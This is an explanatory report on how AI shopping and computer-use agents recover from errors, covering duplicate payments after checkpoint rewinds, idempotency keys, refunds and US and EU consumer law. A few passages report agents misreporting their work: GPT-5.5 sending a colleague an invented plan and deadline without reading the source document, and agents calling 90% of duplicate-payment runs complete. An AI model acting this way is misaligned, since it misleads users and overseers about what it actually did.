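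*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to longer tasks that often involve several applications. Its 2,250 test cases come from 619 failed runs, and the agent takes control as many as 25 steps after the error. The agent sees the earlier steps as its own history, with no warning that one was wrong.

### Returning to an earlier state

In Bang and colleagues' tests, agents rarely returned to the earlier state without being told to. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a computer-use version of GPT-5.4 had limited success, and EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically for computer use, succeeded in less than 1% of cases. However, an agent that fixed the error and carried on with the task would also fail, because it would no longer be at the point from which the original actions continue.

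When Bang and colleagues told the agents which state to restore, the success rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average. General-purpose models gained the most, while agents trained specifically for computer use gained much less, perhaps because their training consisted mostly of runs that never return to an earlier state. The agents therefore have some ability to go back, but they seldom use it unprompted.

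Adding recovery to complete tasks helped little. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 38.8% to 41.6%. EvoCUA-32B's rate fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B's fell from 17.3% to 15.7%. Bang and colleagues ran each setting only twice, and none of these changes is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

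A failed repair can also confuse the agent later. In one case, an agent was choosing a font and tried to go back. A terminal window then covered the document, but the agent scrolled as if the font menu were still open. A web agent could make the same mistake after a cancellation if it assumed the items were back in its basket.

### Noticing an error and repairing it

Bu and colleagues measured noticing and repairing separately. They counted an agent as noticing an error if its first response after taking over showed that it recognised the problem, and as repairing the error if it went on to complete the task.

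| Agent | Errors noticed | Tasks completed, takeover after 1 step | Tasks completed, takeover after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.1, with Jedi-7B to locate what to click | 34.6% | 44.2% | 29.1% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 37.2% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 46.1% | 33.5% |

GPT-5.1 detected about as many errors alone as it did with a second model to locate buttons and fields, but it completed more than twice as many tasks with that help. Alone, it seems to have often detected an error but failed to make the clicks needed to fix it. With help, it also completed some tasks even though its first response missed the error, so it must have detected the error later or got around it by luck. All four agents did worse when four more steps had followed the error.

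Hu and colleagues' longer tasks were much harder to rescue. The table gives the lowest and highest results across six takeover points. A task counts as completed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Own errors noticed | Tasks completed after own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 16–32% | 19–26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 19–44% | 0–8% |
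| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 8–19% | 7–23% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 22–33% | 2–6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 14–26% | 0–1% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 14–26% | 0–1% |

Skill at ordinary tasks did not reliably predict how well an agent noticed errors. Kimi-K3 completed two-thirds of the ordinary tasks but noticed fewer of its own mistakes than OpenCUA-72B, which completed only one in twenty. Part of the drop from the first column of results to the last arises because the ordinary tasks were shorter and each agent took over only from runs that it had already failed. The results for the strongest agents also come from few cases, since GPT-5.5 accounts for only 69 of the 2,250.

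Noticing an error made little difference. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent had noticed the problem and 12.2% when it had not. Hu and colleagues found that agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged, or corrected one consequence and missed others. In the bicycle example, an agent might cancel the order but forget to write to the parents, or send them an apology without cancelling the order.

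Half of the errors also took at least 17 steps to become obvious, and in 60% of those cases the evidence appeared only at the last step of the run. By then, the agent may no longer have been able to see the original mistake, because the agents in this test kept only the 20 most recent screenshots. A web agent that notices it ordered the wrong size only when it writes its final summary may have missed the free cancellation period.

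In one case, an agent running on EvoCUA-32B had to order one trophy for each award category in a document. The document listed ten categories, but the agent counted nine and ordered nine trophies. The shop was simulated, but a real one would also have accepted the order, and nothing on a confirmation page would have shown that a trophy was missing. To find the mistake, the agent would have had to open the document and count again.

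A saga would handle this by cancelling the order for nine trophies and placing a new one for ten. In a real shop, it would probably be better to order one more, which would add some postage but avoid the cancellation fee and the risk that the shop refuses to cancel. A system that only looks up the compensating action for "place order" would never find this repair, because the best repair depends on what went wrong.

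In another case, GPT-5.5 had to summarise a project document and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It never opened the document, and instead sent the colleague an invented work plan, list of collaborators and deadline of 26 June. The only repair is a second email, which helps less the longer the colleague has been working towards the false deadline.

Training can improve both noticing and repair. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples in which a model inherits an error and goes on to complete the task. On average, the trained model noticed 35.2% of its own errors, up from 19.9%. Training on the same amount of text from successful runs raised the rate only to 23.6%, so most of the gain came from the examples of recovery. Complete repairs remained rare, at 4.7% when the model took over immediately after the error and 0% when it took over at least 20 steps later.

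An agent can also become too suspicious of its own work. Bu and colleagues trained a small model on data that included different shares of steps in which an agent reflects on its mistakes. The model's success rate on OSWorld fell from 21.4% with 10% reflection steps to 14.8% with 30%, which was lower than with none. On a desktop, needless doubt mostly wastes time, but a shopping agent that doubts a correct order might cancel it and lose a discount.

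## Why rewinding the agent can repeat a payment

An agent that cancels an order and places a new one still has a record of the first. Restoring the agent from an earlier checkpoint may erase that record, and the agent can then pay a second time just by following the user's instructions.

### How $500 becomes $1,000

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob:

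1. The agent software saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent writes a random reference for the transfer and sends it to the bank with the amount. The bank moves $500.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt. The reply is malformed, and the agent crashes.
4. The software automatically restores the checkpoint. The agent's memory now contains the user's request but not the transfer.
5. The agent sends the transfer again with a new random reference. The bank treats it as a new transaction, and Bob has $1,000.

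After the crash, everything works as designed. The restore brings back exactly what the checkpoint contained, the agent does what the user asked, and the bank carries out a valid instruction. The repeated payment is hard to find later because each transfer has its own reference and looks legitimate by itself.

The reference in step 2, an idempotency key, should have prevented this. A client sends the key with a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. The server stores the key with the result of the first request. If the same key arrives again, the server returns the stored result and moves no money. A program that gets no reply can therefore keep sending the same request with the same key until it does, and the server will act on it exactly once. The payment company Stripe rejects a repeated key if the request's details, such as the amount, have changed.

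All this depends on the second request carrying the same key as the first. In the example, the agent created the key after the checkpoint, so restoring the checkpoint erased it. A conventional program would lose a random key the same way, so developers have such programs record random values and reuse them after a crash.

A restored language model may also reword the rest of the request, such as the payment note. Zheng and colleagues point out that this can happen even at the model's most predictable setting, because tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips can change the text.

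Zheng and colleagues tested the failure with Claude Code, running on Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that checked references for duplicates. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The test was small and used one model, but the difference leaves little doubt that the restore caused the duplicates. The test doesn't show how often duplicates would occur in practice, because every checkpoint came just before the payment.

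Users have reported related problems in all twelve agent frameworks that Zheng and colleagues surveyed. The reports include emails that CrewAI sent again and repeated card charges in n8n, a tool for automating work. Some of these cases involve ordinary retries rather than rewinds, but none of the twelve frameworks ensures that a tool call takes effect only once. Someone could also abuse rewinds deliberately, so preventing duplicates matters for security.

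### Effects that repeat and effects that nobody tracks

Wu and colleagues call the second payment an effect replay, and they give an example in which a replay occurs together with an orphaned effect. An agent asks a cloud provider for a new access credential, intending to note its identifier and then cancel the old one. The provider creates the credential, but the agent crashes before saving the identifier. After the rollback, the agent requests another credential and manages only that one. The first new credential is orphaned because it stays active but nobody is tracking it.

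An orphaned effect can also occur without a repeat. Suppose an agent books a hotel, crashes, and chooses a different hotel after the restore. An idempotency key wouldn't block the second booking, because it is a different request. The traveller would have two rooms, and the agent would have a record of only one.

Wu and colleagues studied 1,735 executions, 347 on each of five systems, and found 40 (2.3%) in which an outside effect remained after the rollback but the agent's record of it was gone. LangGraph accounted for 17, Hermes for 11, CrewAI for 7, Cline for 4 and E2B for 1. The count combines both forms and includes cases where a repeat was possible but had not yet happened. A manual check suggested that the automated analysis had missed about one case in ten.

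The 2.3% rate is low mainly because few of the tasks changed anything through an outside service. A shopping agent makes such a change with every purchase, so the rate is not a useful estimate of its risk.

Saving a checkpoint as close to the payment as possible doesn't fully solve the problem, because the payment and the checkpoint are separate steps and the agent can crash between them. If the agent pays first, a crash can leave the payment unrecorded, and the agent pays again. If it first saves that it has paid, a crash can leave a record of a payment that never happened, and the supplier doesn't get the money. Wu and colleagues forced a failure between the two steps in 96 workflows and tried both orders.

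| Action | Workflows | Failed when the agent acted first | Failed when it saved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |

These failure rates apply only when a crash falls in this gap, which may last a fraction of a second but can be longer than a developer expects. In another test, a LangGraph workflow paid an invoice and fetched the receipt in a single step. The receipt request failed after the payment had gone through but before LangGraph's next checkpoint, so LangGraph reran the whole step and paid the invoice a second time under the same approval. Putting the payment and the receipt request in separate steps would have shortened the gap but not eliminated it.

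### What frameworks promise when a run resumes

To prevent repeats, a developer needs to know which steps a framework will run again. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) sets out six rules for resuming a run and tests five frameworks against them. One rule is that an outside effect happens at most once on each path through the task, and another is that a single approval can release a paused action only once. The tests use fixed sequences of operations without a language model, so any repeats come from the framework.

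Three of the frameworks have quite different policies on completed work:

| Framework | What its documentation promises | What Khan measured |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Completed work does not run again | Completed steps with outside effects ran again |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | It reuses the results of completed tasks | This held after a pause for user input, but recorded work ran again after a forced shutdown |
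| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Code before a pause may run again, so developers must make it safe to repeat | The code ran again, as documented |

The LlamaIndex policy requires the most care from developers, but they know about it, whereas a developer who trusts CrewAI's documentation might leave out the protection that would prevent a second payment. These results apply to the versions tested, and Khan found that two older LangGraph faults were absent from the tested release.

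Approvals can cause repeated actions even without a crash. In one set of tests, several processes resumed the same paused run at once, as might happen if two servers both received the user's "yes". In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the action awaiting approval. Khan built a recovery layer called REMIT, which keeps a ledger of effects and can record in shared storage that an approval has been used. With this option on, REMIT let one process continue and refused the others.

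Recovery software also has to distinguish a retry from a fork, in which the user deliberately returns to an earlier point to try another path. A retry should not pay again, but a fork may need to. Khan proves that software can't always get both right if the two requests look identical. For example, if it receives "continue from the approval, answer yes" a second time, it can't tell whether to ignore the message as an accidental duplicate or carry out the action as a fork, so it has to respond to both in the same way. Choosing at random would still be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. A request for a fork therefore has to be marked as one.

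Even with a marker, Khan's rules allow one payment on each fork. If a user goes back after a payment to try another seat and then reaches the payment page again, the rules would allow a second payment. For cases where a repeat is unacceptable even if requested, Khan recommends adding an idempotency key to the payment itself. The key would have to identify the purchase rather than the fork, because otherwise each fork would get a new key.

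### Keys and records outside the checkpoint

The safest place for a key is in storage that a rewind doesn't change. Before the payment goes out, the agent software, rather than the model, creates the key and writes a log entry such as "about to send Bob $500, key 7F3". It then sends the request and adds the bank's reply to the log. This avoids the choice between paying first and saving first, because the first entry records only a planned payment.

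After a restore, the software checks the log before it lets the agent pay. If the log contains the bank's reply, the software gives that reply to the agent and doesn't send another request. If the log contains only the intention to pay, the software can send the request again with the same key, provided that the bank accepts keys and still has this one stored. Servers may keep keys for a limited time, so a key from last month may no longer prevent a duplicate payment.

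The best evidence for keys comes from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), which reports 25,930 simulated episodes with nine recent models. The agents posted messages, charged customers and started software deployments while the test software caused faults. The tests covered retries rather than rewinds, so the agents still knew they had sent a request, whereas a restored agent would not.

In one part of the study, Li compared what happened when only a few of the services accepted keys with what happened when all of them did. The table shows how often four models produced a duplicate in each case.

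| Fault | Few services accept keys | All services accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The action succeeded but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| The request was still on its way when the agent gave up | 61% | 9% |
| A batch was only partly complete | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates show why the model shouldn't manage the keys. When a request was still on its way and the agent retried with the original key, none of 432 retries produced a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of 56 retries did. In two cases, the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both retries produced duplicates. Li suggests that the agent software assign one key to each intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies.

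The agents also seldom realised what had happened. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, they reported the task as completed.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built and tested software that creates the key outside the model. It calculates the key as

$$
k = \mathrm{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{type of action},\ \text{details},\ \text{time window}).
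$$

After an unclear reply, the software also checks whether the action has already taken effect and tries again only if it has not. In two simulated office tasks with the highest fault rate, duplicates fell from 72% to 20% and from 76% to 20%. The comparison agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the software would probably have helped a more careful agent less. Each percentage comes from only 25 runs of one model, Gemini Flash-Lite.

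The formula alone would not prevent every repeat payment after a rewind. If the model rewords the payment note, the key changes. With ten-minute windows, a payment at 10:09 and its repeat at 10:11 would also get different keys. The formula could also block an intended payment, since two identical $20 gifts to the same person within one window would get the same key and the server would ignore the second. Storing the first key and reusing it for the retry prevents the repeat payments, and giving each intended payment its own log entry allows both gifts to go through.

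Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a working system that records what it intends to do before it contacts an outside service. If the system crashes before it gets a definite result, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not resend the request when it restarts. It requests a receipt only if the service supports this, and otherwise it can mark the task as needing attention. All 33 tasks in Zhang's evaluation passed the safety checks, but the checks mainly covered permissions and data flows, so the result is little evidence about duplicate payments.

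ACRFence, a design by Zheng and colleagues, logs requests and their answers, even for services without keys. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with the logged ones, ignoring fields that normally change between runs, such as references and times. If the amount, recipient and purpose match an earlier payment, ACRFence returns the recorded answer without sending the request. If the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the request and shows the agent the earlier payment. The agent can then continue only by explicitly starting a new branch.

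This would have stopped the second $500 transfer, but Zheng and colleagues had not implemented ACRFence when they published, so there are no measurements of how well it works. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misclassify requests. For example, a user might owe Bob $500 for rent and another $500 for a loan. If the agent crashes after paying the rent, ACRFence should return the recorded answer for the rent but let the loan repayment through, even though the two requests may differ only in a short note.

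### When the provider's records are unclear

A log can show that the agent sent a request but not always what became of it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes how software can use the provider's records to decide what to do next. The software keeps a set $B_t$ of all the situations that fit what it has seen so far. After each action $a$ and observation $o$, it updates the set:

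$$
B_{t+1} = \{\, f(s,a) : s \in B_t,\ \mathrm{obs}(s,a) = o \,\}.
$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the situation that results from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\mathrm{obs}(s,a)$ is what the software would then observe. The software keeps only the situations whose predicted observation matches what it saw. It may take an action only if the action is safe in every remaining situation, even the unlikely ones.

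Suppose the transfer to Bob timed out, the bank doesn't accept keys, and the software doesn't see the transfer on the account page. If the page is up to date, the transfer hasn't completed, but the bank may still be processing it, so paying again isn't safe. If the bank guarantees that every transfer appears or fails within an hour, the software can wait an hour, look again, and pay if there is still no transfer. Without such a guarantee, it has to hand the case to a person.

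Zhu and colleagues built this system and tested it with simulated providers. A planner that looks several steps ahead safely completed 28 of 37 cases. Three simpler methods with the same safety check also completed 28, including one that mainly checks first and waits if necessary. The planner used about 9.5 seconds of computing time in total, compared with 0.14 seconds for one of the rule-based methods. A developer could therefore start with the simple rules.

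The planner was more useful as an adviser to language models. Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, attempted 58 runs with only the available evidence and another 58 with the planner's advice as well. With the advice, they safely completed 30 runs, up from 9, and the safety check blocked 123 unsafe proposals, down from 317. Zhu and colleagues did not test advice from the simple rules, which might have helped just as much.

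In all these tests, the software had a complete list of the ways each provider could behave. Real banks and shops don't publish such lists, and the safety check can't protect against behavior missing from the list it is given.

### When a shop's form accepts no key

Most of these remedies require the agent to call a service directly and add a key to the request. A web agent can't add one to a shop's order form. A reference in the delivery notes would help someone recognise the order later, but the shop's server wouldn't reject a second order with the same note.

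The agent's software can still keep a log that survives a rewind. Before the agent clicks "Place order", the software should record the shop, the products, the total, the time and the number of the latest order in the account. After a rewind, it should read this log before it lets the agent go to the checkout.

If the log shows a click but no order number, the agent can look for a confirmation email, a pending card payment or a new order in the account. A matching order shows that the purchase went through, so the agent can record its number and continue the task. Comparing it with the order number recorded before the click helps the agent avoid mistaking an older purchase for the new one. A pending card payment is weaker evidence, because a bank can set money aside for an order that the shop then fails to create.

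An empty order list is much harder to interpret. Li proves that checking alone can't rule out duplicates if the first request may still be on its way. Suppose the agent always completes the purchase within time $T$ if the shop never received the first order. To do that, it has to order again by then. If the shop did receive the order but is slow to process it, the agent sees the same empty list and does the same thing. It therefore places a duplicate whenever

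$$
\delta > T + \lambda,
$$

where $\delta$ is how long the shop takes to process the first order and $\lambda$ is how long a new order takes to appear in the list. If the agent reorders within 30 minutes and the list is up to 3 minutes behind, any first order that takes more than 33 minutes leads to a duplicate.

Waiting longer before checking makes this less likely. In Li's tests, when every delayed request took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking handled 99% of cases correctly. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour raised the share handled correctly to only 84%, and episodes took about 50 minutes on average. That wait might be acceptable when buying a kettle, but not when buying the last seat on a flight, which could sell in the meantime.

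The remaining option is to ask the user before ordering again. The stronger models in Li's tests produced fewer duplicates on services with no list to check (13%) than on services with an up-to-date list (28%). Without a list, they asked a simulated human operator in 87% of cases, but when there was one they usually relied on it, even if the first request was still on its way. The simulated operator always knew what had happened, whereas a real user might have to call the shop to find out.

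None of these studies tested this procedure on real shop forms. If the first order did fail, an agent that stops to ask may leave the user without a kettle. For an expensive or non-refundable purchase, stopping is usually better than risking a second charge. If the item is cheap, easy to cancel and needed soon, the user could reasonably tell the agent in advance to wait a few minutes, check once more and then reorder.

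## Cancellation, refunds and disputes when an agent has bought something

The payment for a wrong order also becomes harder to undo as the order moves towards delivery. At first the shop can cancel the payment without charging the user. Later the user needs a refund, a legal right or the help of a bank.

### How far the order has gone

Suppose a user asks a web agent for an electric kettle, and the agent orders a stovetop kettle for $38. The card payment has two main steps. The bank that issued the card (the issuer) approves the $38 and sets it aside, which is called authorisation. The shop then claims the money, which is called capture. Many shops capture when they dispatch the goods, while others do it immediately. The losses in the table are invented, for a shop with fairly ordinary terms.

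| Stage | Available undo | Who has to agree | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised, not captured | Void | The shop | Nothing, but the $38 may stay on hold for some days |
| Captured, not dispatched | Cancellation and refund | The shop | Nothing, after a few days' wait |
| Dispatched, not delivered | Stopping or refusing the parcel, then a refund | The shop, and the courier if it has to stop the parcel | $6, which the shop deducts for delivery |
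| Delivered, return period open | Return and refund | The shop, unless the law gives a right to return | $8 for postage |
| Return period over | Voluntary refund | The shop | $38, less whatever the kettle sells for |

A void is a notice to the issuer that the shop will not claim the money. It is the closest thing to a rollback in card payments, because the user never pays. Only the shop's side can send it, and the issuer usually keeps the hold in place while the shop can still capture the payment. If the shop cancels the order but does not send a void, the hold eventually expires.

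A refund is a new payment in the opposite direction. The user may get all $38 back, but the shop often still pays a processing fee for the original charge. If the kettle has already shipped, the shop has also paid for delivery and may have to resell it as an opened item.

Once the payment has been captured, the user can also ask the card issuer for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop through the card network. The user doesn't need the shop's consent but does need a recognised reason, such as fraud, non-delivery or goods that differ from their description. None of these applies to the stovetop kettle, which arrived as described. Reporting the purchase as fraudulent would be a false claim, which the payments industry calls friendly fraud.

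The shop can also contest a chargeback. According to Mekkaoui's *Chargebacks*, Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 lets a US shop defeat a fraud claim by showing earlier, undisputed purchases made from the same device or internet address. If an agent placed a genuine order through a browser on a rented cloud machine, the shop may lack this evidence, because the user's earlier purchases came from their own laptop.

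The way an agent pays can complicate an ordinary return. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* describes how the payment company Stripe gives the agent a one-time virtual card for the exact price, then charges the user's real card. Some retail executives said these temporary cards made returns harder to process. This is probably because shops normally refund the card used for the purchase, and the temporary card doesn't match any card the user has. The agent's software should therefore keep the payment details along with the order number.

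### What shopping protocols let an agent cancel

A web agent has to find each shop's cancel button. Shopping protocols, which let an agent send standard requests to a shop's server, could remove that step. OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, and Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol with several retailers in January 2026.

In their first versions, both protocols let an agent create, change, complete or cancel a checkout session, which is roughly a basket on its way to payment. The cancel request works only until the checkout is complete, so it can't cancel an order the agent has already placed.

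After the purchase, the shop mostly sends information to the agent's provider rather than receiving it. It can report that it has dispatched the kettle or issued a refund, and it supplies a link to its own order page. The first version of each protocol had no standard request for cancelling a completed order or starting a return, so the agent had to follow the link or contact customer service. Both protocols change often, and shops can add their own functions, so developers should check the current specification.

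Adding the missing cancellation request would be fairly simple for orders that the shop has not yet dispatched, and Gray's proposal for travel bookings could serve as a model. Software can order a postage label for a return, but a person would still need to take the parcel to the post office.

### Debit cards and Regulation E

If the shop refuses a refund, the user may turn to the bank. In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers can lose to unauthorised debit card payments and other unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* counts a transfer as unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

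The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is "fully liable" for those transfers until the bank hears that the person no longer has permission.

It is not obvious that this covers software. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. But the user has trouble on every reading:

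- If the company that runs the agent counts as the person, the user gave that company access, and the exclusion applies.
- If the agent is simply the user's tool, the user initiated the transfer.
- If no person other than the user was involved, the transfer fails the first part of the definition.

The Swedish news article *Bankerna*, in Realtid, reported in November 2026 that no regulator or court had yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone the consumer has given access to. Until one does, a user who gave an agent a debit card should expect to pay for its mistakes.

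The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if somebody obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. If a criminal tricks the user into handing over card details and buys a kettle, the legal position is therefore different from when an agent buys one by misreading the request.

Several banks have written into their contracts that an agent's actions can count as the customer's own. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase's updated terms, effective in January 2027, treat everything an agent does with a customer's access as authorised. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* is more cautious, warning in its summary for customers that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The full terms took effect on 24 November 2026. According to Realtid,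 they require customers to keep proof that they have withdrawn an agent's access.

Such terms mainly concern agents that log in to a bank account, not agents that type a card number into a shop's checkout. They also can't remove protections that Regulation E guarantees, and both banks acknowledge legal limits in their terms. Withdrawing an agent's access will limit later losses, but it won't recover the $38.

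### Credit cards and apparent authority

Regulation Z generally limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines unauthorised use as use by a person who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder receives no benefit.

Apparent authority arises when a cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone is allowed to use the card. State law determines whether it exists. In a case published by FindLaw, a US appeals court considered whether an employee had apparent authority to use her company's American Express card, although both sides agreed that she had no actual or implied authority. The court found that the company could create apparent authority by repeatedly paying her charges without objection. A user who keeps paying for an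 agent's odd purchases might similarly weaken a later claim that they were unauthorized.

CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* is more directly relevant to an agent that exceeds its instructions. If a cardholder lets someone use the card and that person exceeds the permission given, the cardholder is liable until the issuer is told that the permission has ended. The comment refers to people such as relatives and co-workers, so applying it to AI agents is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Some bank executives told Mint that their banks planned to compare authorising an agent to lending a card to a relative or friend.

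Credit cards offer two other routes, but neither helps much with the kettle. The first is a billing dispute over goods that the consumer did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, this gives consumers more scope to dispute a purchase than the debit rules do, but customers may present simple regret as a problem with delivery or acceptance. The shop delivered the kettle that the agent ordered, so a claim that it was "not delivered as agreed" should fail. Refusing the parcel may not be enough either, because the refused goods in the official examples did not comply with the contract.

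The second route lets a cardholder raise against the issuer any claim that would be valid against the shop. Under the CFPB commentary, this creates no new claim, so if the shop owes no refund, neither does the issuer. The regulation also generally requires the purchase to exceed $50 and to have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home. A $38 kettle wouldn't qualify, even if the claim against the shop were valid. Issuers and card networks can be more generous than the law requires, but the user can't rely on that.

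### Errors in automated transactions

A user can't show that the kettle order isn't binding just by pointing out that an agent placed it. Almost every US state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did.

Section 10 allows an individual to avoid some mistaken orders. Maine Legislature's *§9410. Effect of change or error* and West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error* are two of the state versions. The rule applies when a person makes an error while dealing with the other side's electronic agent, such as a shop's ordering program, and that program offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must also:

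1. notify the shop promptly after learning of the error, and say that the order was unintended;
2. take reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroy them if the shop asks for that;
3. not have used the goods or benefited from them.

Suppose a person who wants 2 kettles types 22 into a form that places the order as soon as they press Enter. This is close to the situation the rule was written for. If the shop had first shown a review page with 22 kettles and an edit button, it would have a good answer to a complaint, because the person had a chance to correct the number.

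The wording doesn't fit an error by the user's own agent well, because the user gave the right instruction and the mistake arose between two programs. The user could argue that the agent was only a tool, so its error counts as the user's own. The usual review page would still defeat that claim even if the agent ignored it, just as it would if a person hadn't read it.

If section 10's rules don't apply, the ordinary law of mistake and the shop's contract do. A contract can't change this fallback or the rule on individual errors, as the Washington, D.C., version published by Justia shows. The law of mistake tends to help the buyer most when the shop knew, or should have known, about the mistake. An order for 2,000 kettles to a private flat might alert the shop to a mistake, but an order for one stovetop kettle gives it no reason to suspect one.

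### The European right to withdraw

In the United States, no general federal rule lets consumers return an online purchase because it was a mistake. In the European Union, the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online contracts without giving a reason. For goods, the period normally ends 14 days after delivery. If the seller fails to explain the right, the period can last up to a year longer.

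The EU right of withdrawal is the most useful legal remedy for an agent's mistake, because nobody has to prove what the user asked for. Suppose an agent buys a kettle from an EU shop for €38, plus €5 for standard delivery. If the user tells the shop within the 14-day withdrawal period and sends the kettle back within another 14 days, the shop has to refund €43, though it may wait until it receives the kettle or proof of posting. The user normally pays for return postage, say €8. If the agent chose express delivery for €12, the shop still refunds only the €5 price of standard delivery.

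The user can unpack the kettle and examine it as they would in a shop, but has to pay for any value it loses through further use. Boiling water in it every morning for a week would probably reduce the refund.

The exceptions cover many of the purchases where being able to undo an agent's action matters most. Consumers have no right to withdraw from an order for personalised goods or food that spoils quickly, or from a hotel booking or concert ticket for a particular date. For sealed hygiene products, the right ends once they are opened, and for digital content it can end when the download starts, if the consumer has agreed to this. The right doesn't cover flights. The directive also covers only consumers who buy from businesses, so it doesn't help a company whose agent orders the wrong office chairs, or anyone buying from a private seller.

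Since 19 June 2026, an amendment to the directive has required sellers to offer an online withdrawal function for contracts made through a website or app. It works in two steps:

1. The consumer selects a function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, and gives a name, details that identify the contract, and an electronic address for the reply.
2. The consumer confirms the withdrawal, and the seller sends an acknowledgement with its content, date and time.

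The withdrawal function has to be easy to find and available throughout the withdrawal period, so a web agent can look for much the same control in every shop. The acknowledgement is better evidence than a changed button that the withdrawal was submitted. The function doesn't extend the right of withdrawal to exempt goods, and the agent still has to arrange the return.

### What payment companies have added

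Payment companies are preparing for disputes in which the user denies asking for what the agent bought. Their main new measure so far is to record the user's request before the agent buys anything.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses digitally signed records, called mandates, whose signatures show who approved them and whether they were changed later. If the user is present at the checkout, the user signs the exact basket and price. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the user signs the limits in advance, such as "one electric kettle, at most $40". Another mandate shows the card network and the issuer that an agent took part.

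According to Mondaq, Visa's rules require a company that lets users buy through agents to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce the limits and keep records of the transaction. Following the rules will probably protect the company from network fines, but a customer can still sue it for breach of contract.

Visa and Mastercard also supply agentic tokens, which replace the card number. According to Mint, the data packaged with a token can include what the user wants, the spending limit and whether the network trusts the agent. These controls can stop some bad purchases, but they don't by themselves require anyone to refund the ones that get through.

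American Express has gone further by promising to cover certain mistakes. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions for its planned Agent Purchase Protection:

- The user pays with a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express the purchase instruction that the user approved.
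- The purchase deviates from that instruction.
- The user has first started a return with the shop, where that is possible.

The cover would include the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. In the kettle example, it might pay the $8 for return postage after the shop refunded $38. American Express may reject a claim if the instruction was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It also reserves the right to change the terms at any time.

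In autumn 2026, American Express's protection for incorrect AI purchases was still only a promise. The company published Intent Intelligence, its framework for recording instructions, on 13 October, but the framework had no live integrations yet, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026). American Express had also not yet released the full terms of the protection. In November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* called American Express the only card provider currently offering such cover. Before relying on it, users should check that their agent is registered and that the protection has started.

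The framework is meant to prevent some errors. ABC Money explains that the user first approves the instruction and its limits, such as the shop and the budget. The agent then exchanges proof of this approval for a payment credential, and later checks compare the purchase with what the user approved. But a $38 stovetop kettle from the right shop could pass a check of the shop and the budget. American Express would need the contents of the basket to detect the mistake, and Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that merchants don't have to share them.

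### What a signed record can settle

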